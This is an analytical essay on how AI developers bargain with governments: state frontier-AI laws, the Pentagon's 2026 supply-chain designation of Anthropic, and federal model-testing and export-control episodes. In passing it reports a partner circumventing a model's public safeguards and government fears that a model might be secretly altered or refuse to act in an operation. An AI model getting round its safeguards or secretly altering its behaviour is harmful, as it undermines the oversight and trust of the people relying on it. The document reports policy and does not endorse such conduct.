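The audit requirement that Illinois revived is also less demanding than the one in California's SB 1047. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the law, including its duty to take reasonable care. In Illinois, they check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass, although the public would at least know that an outsider had compared its conduct with its promises.

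Structural power may also explain why Illinois passed a stricter law. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state has fewer AI jobs to lose than California, but its residents still buy AI products. On this view, states with many customers and few developers can be expected to pass the strictest laws. Illinois fits the prediction, but it also acted last, after two other states had done most of the drafting and after well-publicised AI incidents that Didech cited in support of the bill. A strict law in another state without AI companies would be better evidence, especially if California still didn't require audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported that Wiener expects that audits could return in California under the next governor.

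None of the three states has restored the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks or the fines linked to the cost of training. These terms would have limited what developers may build or sell, or made violations very expensive. The terms that the states did restore require developers to disclose information, which most already did to some extent.

The spread of these laws also helps explain why companies fought so hard over California's bill in 2024. Like the rule in the earlier example that other countries might copy, the bill could lead to similar laws elsewhere. A developer would now have to leave all three states to avoid this kind of law, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that those states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market.

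### The obsolescing bargain

Structural power depends on investment that has not happened yet. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company's bargaining position weakens after it invests, a pattern known as the *obsolescing bargain*. Before building a mine, a company can choose between countries and demand low taxes. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can ask for more.

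Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will earn 150 after running costs. The company won't build unless it expects to keep at least 100, so the government can take no more than 50. Once the mine is built, if its equipment would sell for only 10, the company will keep operating for anything above 10, so the government can take almost 140. A company that foresees this may refuse to build, even though both sides would gain from the original terms. This is another commitment problem, because the government can't easily make a credible promise to stick to those terms.

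The American companies Kennecott and Anaconda experienced this in Chile, where they owned the largest copper mines. Chile needed their money and expertise to develop the mines and at first taxed them lightly, but it demanded more as the mines became established and Chileans learned to run them. In the 1960s Kennecott sold the state 51% of its mine, El Teniente. Kennecott paid for expansion with loans and long-term sales contracts, which gave American agencies, foreign banks and foreign customers an interest in how Chile treated the company. Anaconda kept full ownership of its main mines until 1969. In 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the industry, and both companies lost their mines. Kennecott had less of its own money at risk than Anaconda and more allies to help it seek compensation.

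### What an AI developer can move

Many of an AI developer's assets are easier to move than a mine. A developer can copy a trained model to another state in hours and change its place of incorporation with some legal work. If it rents computing power, it can sign the next contract elsewhere. Researchers can also move, but many have families and professional networks in the San Francisco area, and some would join a competitor rather than relocate. A company that left California might therefore lose some of the researchers who made it valuable.

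Data centres are much more like mines. The chips can be moved at some cost, but the buildings, power lines and cooling systems can't. A state competing for a data centre is in the weak position Chile was in before its mines were built, and its position should strengthen after construction. However, a company that plans to build another data centre every year or two always has new investment to offer, so its bargaining position may not weaken the way Vernon predicted. The owner may also be a cloud company rather than the developer, in which case state pressure on the data centre affects the developer only indirectly.

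Developers can move their other assets more easily than their customers. California's AI laws get most of their force from this, because they apply to companies that serve Californians, wherever those companies are based. The state can make compliance a condition of doing business with nearly 40 million people, though it can't seize a model as Chile seized a mine.

This suggests that developers influenced Newsom more through future jobs than through any real prospect of withdrawing their products. It also explains why moving to another state was a poor alternative to bargaining with California. A federal override would be much better for developers, because it would remove the state's rules while letting them keep their offices, staff and customers.

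### Asking Washington to override the states

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called *pre-emption*. The prospect of pre-emption improves a developer's position if it doesn't reach a deal with a state. OpenAI's 2024 letter argued for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, and the company later told Newsom that developers should have to comply only with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

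The prospect of being overridden by Congress can lead a state to weaken its own bill. Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to a state and a light one 60. If Congress has a 50% chance of overriding the strict law and a 10% chance of overriding the light one, the strict law is worth 50 on average and the light one 54. The state would choose the light law even if no company could stop it from passing the strict one.

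Attempts at pre-emption have so far failed to remove these laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress, or how much a state needs the money.

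Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said states had to act because Congress and the president were unwilling to. All three laws still stood in December 2026. California's had been in force for eleven months, and New York's law and parts of Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also weakens the complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules. California can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets that standard then satisfies the state's reporting rules too. A company that still wants federal pre-emption therefore probably wants weaker rules as well as uniform ones.

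### Spending on elections

A legislator who thinks a bill is good for the state may still oppose it if supporting it would attract millions of dollars in hostile campaign advertising. One well-known defeat could frighten other legislators, so carrying out an expensive threat against one candidate can help a company by making its later threats more believable.

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light, national AI rules. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who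 want stronger AI safeguards.

The spending did not stop Illinois legislators from passing SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, nine months after Leading the Future began. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill, so its sponsors had less reason to fear industry money than sponsors of a bill like SB 1047 would. The spending may also have discouraged legislators from proposing stricter terms, which would not show up in a count of bills passed and defeated.

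### Do large developers want regulation?

People often suspect that large AI companies support safety laws because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited from the bans. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and established developers would be the bootleggers, who gain when rules raise their competitors' costs.

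The theory fits SB 1047 poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Critics said it would still hurt small companies by discouraging Meta and others from releasing free models, but that effect would have given a developer that sells access to its models another reason to support the bill.

The later laws don't fit well either with the idea that AI companies use regulation to hold back start-ups. SB 53 at first defined large developers by computing power alone. In July 2025 a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents. A company using the law to hold back start-ups would have wanted a low threshold. The companies that now support these laws have to carry out most of the duties themselves.

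Ordinary cost-cutting explains more of the record. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and objected to state regulation again in 2025. It supported SB 315 in 2026, after the liability rules and large fines had been dropped and two other states had similar laws. Anthropic moved from conditional to full support as the bills came closer to what it had asked for. R Street itself recognises that companies may help write moderate rules for a related reason, to avoid harsher ones later.

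It is harder to dismiss the narrower suspicion that a developer wants to burden other large companies. Anthropic's August 2024 letter noted that some developers had no safety plan and that others had been vague about theirs. A law that requires all of them to have a plan adds little expense for a company that already has one, and more for a competitor that does not. Anthropic could sincerely want safer competitors and also gain from their higher costs, and its support for a bill would not show which of these motivated it.

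A company's support for rules that require more than it already does would be better evidence of its motives. The Illinois audits are the closest example so far. An outsider checks each developer's compliance every year, and TechNet was still objecting to the audits when OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. But each company can limit what the auditor will find by writing a framework that promises only what it already does.

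## The Pentagon and Anthropic: refusing the government's terms

In the state disputes, governments wanted more limits on AI than most companies did, but in early 2026 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, wanted fewer. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude models, and Anthropic kept two of the restrictions.

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, not its regulator. Their dispute still belongs with the other cases because it was about who sets and polices limits on the use of AI, and because the government responded to Anthropic's refusal with powers that no private customer has. It declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Two courts have since ruled on this punishment, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

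### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's rules for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans.

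The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

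Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. A promise to obey the law would therefore have addressed neither concern.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the government's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, to stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The act lets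 the president direct private industry for national defence.

### Refusal and punishment

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

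The negotiations were still under way. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memo justifying the designation, Michael had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

They did not reach a deal. Also on 4 March, a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei attacked both the Pentagon and OpenAI. The memo can't have helped the talks, but the court did not explain why they failed.

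### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Accounts of what it restricts conflict.

In his January memo, Hegseth required every supplier to accept "any lawful use" terms, and he had told Amodei that other companies did not share Anthropic's objections. This suggests that OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. In his internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them.

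OpenAI describes its contracts very differently. In July it said they prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two prohibitions are close to Anthropic's exceptions, and the third goes beyond them.

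Both descriptions could be accurate. A contract can ban "mass domestic surveillance" and still allow every lawful use if the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. Anthropic wanted a limit that went beyond the law. The contracts may also differ in who decides whether a use breaks the rules. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". The terms may have changed between February and July.

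The strength of OpenAI's restrictions matters for judging the Pentagon's motives. If they are as strong as Anthropic's were, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for requesting terms it accepted from OpenAI. If they only repeat existing law, the Pentagon applied the same rule to both companies.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713, the second of which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each lets the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier without following the usual procedure for banning a contractor. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies must challenge exclusions under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

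In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the punishment on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1.

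| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, because it openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks |
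| Milder measures | The Pentagon never properly considered them | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute |

The D.C. Circuit's decision depends heavily on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier manipulates a product if it deliberately trains the product to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He also said the two rulings could coexist, because the law in the California case covers only adversaries, a word that implies bad intent.

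In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" must be read alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Otherwise, a contractor that insists on lawful restrictions must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", she wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access.

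The courts disagreed about free speech partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went well beyond Pentagon purchasing. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic had criticised it in public. The D.C. majority took this as a sign that the criticism had not caused the exclusion, while Lin concluded that officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished Anthropic in public. The different wording of the two laws can't explain the disagreement about free speech.

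Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three reversals are a small sample, and the request was still pending.

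### The government's case

Hegseth's main argument was about sovereignty. Elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over military decisions, even if its restrictions are sensible. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because if each had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to know what each model allowed.

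Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for a company's permission. After the D.C. ruling, Michael said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

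The government's second argument was about reliability. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. An Anthropic executive later reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

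Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it, because nobody can test a model in every situation that will arise in war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could have checked each system for uses that Claude might refuse, but the majority accepted that this would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

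The government also denies that it punished Anthropic for speaking out. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and during that time the Pentagon gave it security clearance and a large contract. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a term that the department considered essential.

Parts of this case are weaker than they first appear. The health agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, not the one built for government, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation in question. Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software to develop weapons, but according to RedState the company allows it. The argument about sovereignty does not depend on any of these incidents.

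### The critics' case

Anthropic's defenders say the Pentagon could have fully resolved both concerns by no longer buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. A customer worried about reliability gains nothing by also banning the product from civilian agencies, or by forbidding its contractors to deal with the supplier on unrelated work. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

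Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with reliability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The Pentagon appears to have decided first and found reasons later. Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the only one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the D.C. Circuit that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext".

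The government's stated reasons also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, which leaves mistrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling it out.

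Finally, critics point to the government's other dealings with Anthropic. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth threatened to use a law meant for companies that national defence depends on. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing security flaws.

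Inconsistency doesn't prove retaliation, though. A government at war may have to keep using a supplier it distrusts, and a negotiator who sees a contract term as the danger has good reason to keep trying to remove it. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and made his most prominent criticism of them in the same public statement, a day before the punishment. A supplier that refused the same terms without publicity would provide a clearer test, but there is no known example.

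The former officials' other concern applies whatever the motive. If any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, developers have a reason to leave safeguards out.

### Was the threat credible?

In February the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, but it could not switch all its work to them quickly. GenAI.mil already offered models from Google and OpenAI, and Hegseth had announced in January that xAI's Grok would join them. But some classified work ran on Claude, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days from early March to move it. On 11 September it still expected to need until October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

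The Pentagon depended on Claude so much that a threat to remove it immediately would have been hard to believe. The long phase-out made the threat much more credible. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each month without Claude or a replacement does the Pentagon 10 units of harm, and that a replacement takes six months to install. Accepting Anthropic's two exceptions would do 25 units of harm, mostly because other suppliers would ask for exceptions too. Removing Claude at once would do 60, so the Pentagon would rather accept the exceptions. If it keeps using Claude while it switches, the only harm comes from the move itself, perhaps 15 units, so it would rather carry out the threat.

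This worked because Anthropic could not, or would not, cut the Pentagon off first. Once the Pentagon has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic has no way to shut it down. That helped the company in court by undermining the claim that it might sabotage an operation, but it also left Anthropic with little to threaten in return. It could have refused to help with the transition, but Trump had warned of "major civil and criminal consequences", and a refusal in wartime would have supported the argument that Anthropic was unreliable.

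Rival suppliers gave the government bargaining power by shortening the time it needed Claude. They also accepted the government's terms, which made Anthropic's position look like one company's peculiarity instead of an industry standard. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without the leading American models.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
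|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon without a deal | Rival models on GenAI.mil, but some classified work still on Claude | Rival models for classified work too |
| Anthropic without a deal | Facing the loss of all federal business and of customers that sell to the military | Excluded from Pentagon work, but free to sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for other purposes |

In October, both sides had better alternatives to a deal than in February, so they had less to gain from an agreement and were less likely to reach a new one.

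Another weakness of the Pentagon's threats was that giving in might not have prevented the punishment. In court, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. If Amodei had believed that in February, he would have had no reason to accept. But lawyers made the argument months later, and it is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done. The "very close" email suggests that a deal could still have ended the dispute.

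By late February both sides had also committed themselves publicly. Amodei said that his company could not agree in good conscience, and Hegseth said that the Pentagon's position "will never waver". Schelling's warning about incompatible commitments applies here, since any compromise would have embarrassed one of them.

### What courts, employees and public support added

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full punishment could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Losing the contract was therefore a small part of what the company risked by refusing.

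Courts made refusal less expensive. Suppose the full punishment would have cost Anthropic $3 billion in 2026. With the lost contract, refusing would have cost $3.1 billion, and would have been worthwhile only if keeping the two exceptions was worth more than that. If the company expected judges to block two thirds of the punishment, the expected cost of refusing would have been $1.1 billion.

Courts limited the damage quickly. Lin's first order, 17 days after Anthropic sued, suspended Trump's order to the agencies and the ban on commercial dealings, which threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing the Pentagon's own purchases did.

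But courts were a limited outside option, because they could reduce the penalty for refusing but could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had to defeat both designations to be eligible for Pentagon work again. If the cases were independent and it had an even chance in each, its chance of winning both would be one in four. Winning both still would not get it a contract with its two exceptions, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

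Anthropic also had unusually broad support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. So did 149 former judges, retired military officers, and trade associations whose members include government contractors. This support had some legal effect, since Lin cited briefs from AI workers and the trade associations as evidence that the punishment was discouraging public debate. The D.C. Circuit received 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, but still ruled for the Pentagon.

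There is little sign that public support changed the Pentagon's position. The department reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), and Michael repeated in November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

Employees might have helped more by limiting what rival developers could offer. If enough of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave over the Pentagon agreement, Hegseth's alternative to Claude would have been worse. OpenAI's July statement may have been partly meant to reassure them, but the company still supplied the military. Anthropic's own staff probably mattered too. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees who joined for that purpose might have left.

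### What refusal cost and what it gained

Anthropic lost the Pentagon agreement, and by early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department, and some may drop it altogether because it is hard to separate that work from the rest of their business. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic estimates its total lost business in the billions of dollars, though the company has a reason to give a high estimate.

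Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and it raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. By then the company was worth almost $2 trillion. The D.C. Circuit had cited an earlier valuation of over $900 billion as a reason to doubt that the designation had badly hurt Anthropic's reputation.

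The valuation is weak evidence of what refusing cost Anthropic, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the dispute. Lin similarly said that Anthropic's revenue growth did not show what the full punishment would have done, because her injunction was blocking most of it at the time.

Anthropic's clearest gain is that it kept both restrictions in its terms. Customers and employees who care about the restrictions saw the company give up a large contract over them, which is more convincing than a published policy. But nobody has measured how much this helped its business or recruitment.

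It is less clear whether refusing made the two uses any less likely. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that had accepted its terms. If OpenAI's contracts do prohibit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the limits Anthropic wanted still apply at its largest competitor, and the publicity may have helped secure them. If those contracts only repeat existing law, the military can do with other models what Anthropic would not let it do with Claude. Anthropic's refusal would then be like most election boycotts, which don't prevent the result the boycotters object to.

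The Pentagon avoided a precedent that other suppliers could have used and showed that it would carry out an expensive threat, but it lost a supplier whose work it had consistently praised. It has not cut ties completely. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael ruled out war and supply-chain activities but not every use. Other parts of the government also kept dealing with Anthropic, through a testing agreement and export controls on its models.

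Other developers negotiating with the Pentagon now have to take the risk of a supply-chain designation seriously. That could make them readier to accept its terms, or reluctant to let the military depend on their models at all, since a supplier that the Pentagon hardly uses has less to lose from a designation. If the full D.C. Circuit reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a developer that insists on limits, but it would be much harder for it to punish the developer for requesting them.

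## Federal testing agreements and the White House accord

While the Pentagon was moving its work off Claude in 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was arranging to test Anthropic's next models. CAISI checks unreleased models for abilities that could threaten national security. It can't order developers to hand over models, so it relies on voluntary agreements.

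CAISI expanded these agreements in May. In June President Trump invited developers to submit their most capable models for review, and ten days later his administration put export controls on two Anthropic models. In September he signed an accord on safety checks, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was reportedly its main author. Of these steps, only the export controls legally bound developers.

### Access to unreleased models

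Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the office. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). They came during a push for regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), and California's legislature passed SB 1047 that same week.

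The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the testing continued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

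By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a developer can get advice based on classified knowledge that private testers lack. But neither announcement gave CAISI a minimum testing period or any power to delay a release.

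Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review because of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The companies can't have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have known earlier what officials were discussing.

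CAISI's position is insecure because Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis, so a president can rename or redirect it. Its previous director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the office, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to the White House. Developers may be less willing to give a technical agency their unprotected models if political officials can use the test results in other disputes.

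### The June order

The White House first planned something closer to compulsory review. Some officials publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Review was already voluntary in the draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, but the draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

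The order he signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* records. Its text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
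3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The last step goes beyond testing because it lets officials help decide who a developer's first customers are. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That limits what agencies can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws.

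### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June to impose export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. A trusted partner had told the government that it could get around those safeguards. Hadas Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

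The order barred all use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which shows that an export rule of this kind can also take a product off the domestic market.

On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Lutnick's letter to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Lutnick said publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after an order that ruled out using its review programme to require approval.

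OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. The company said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". The controls on Anthropic's models were still in force when he wrote this. They may have made the government's request harder to refuse, although there is no public evidence that they were the deciding factor.

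The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on safety measures in confidence, while companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts flowing. Lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc". There are good reasons to keep a test of cyberattack skills secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning what each developer agreed to, or whether any refused. Linking the talks to contracts also gives the government something to withhold.

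### How voluntary were these agreements?

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described the June order as "voluntary in form". TechTarget warned that participation might be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in March and the export controls in June showed developers what the government could do to a company it distrusted.

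Suppose that a review would delay a model's release by 30 days, and that a developer expects a 20% chance of a 100-day export ban if it releases the model without review, or 20 days of ban on average. If a day of delay and a day of the ban are equally harmful to the developer, it should skip the review. If the June episode leads it to raise its estimate to 40%, the average rises to 40 days and it should take part, even though the terms of the review are the same.

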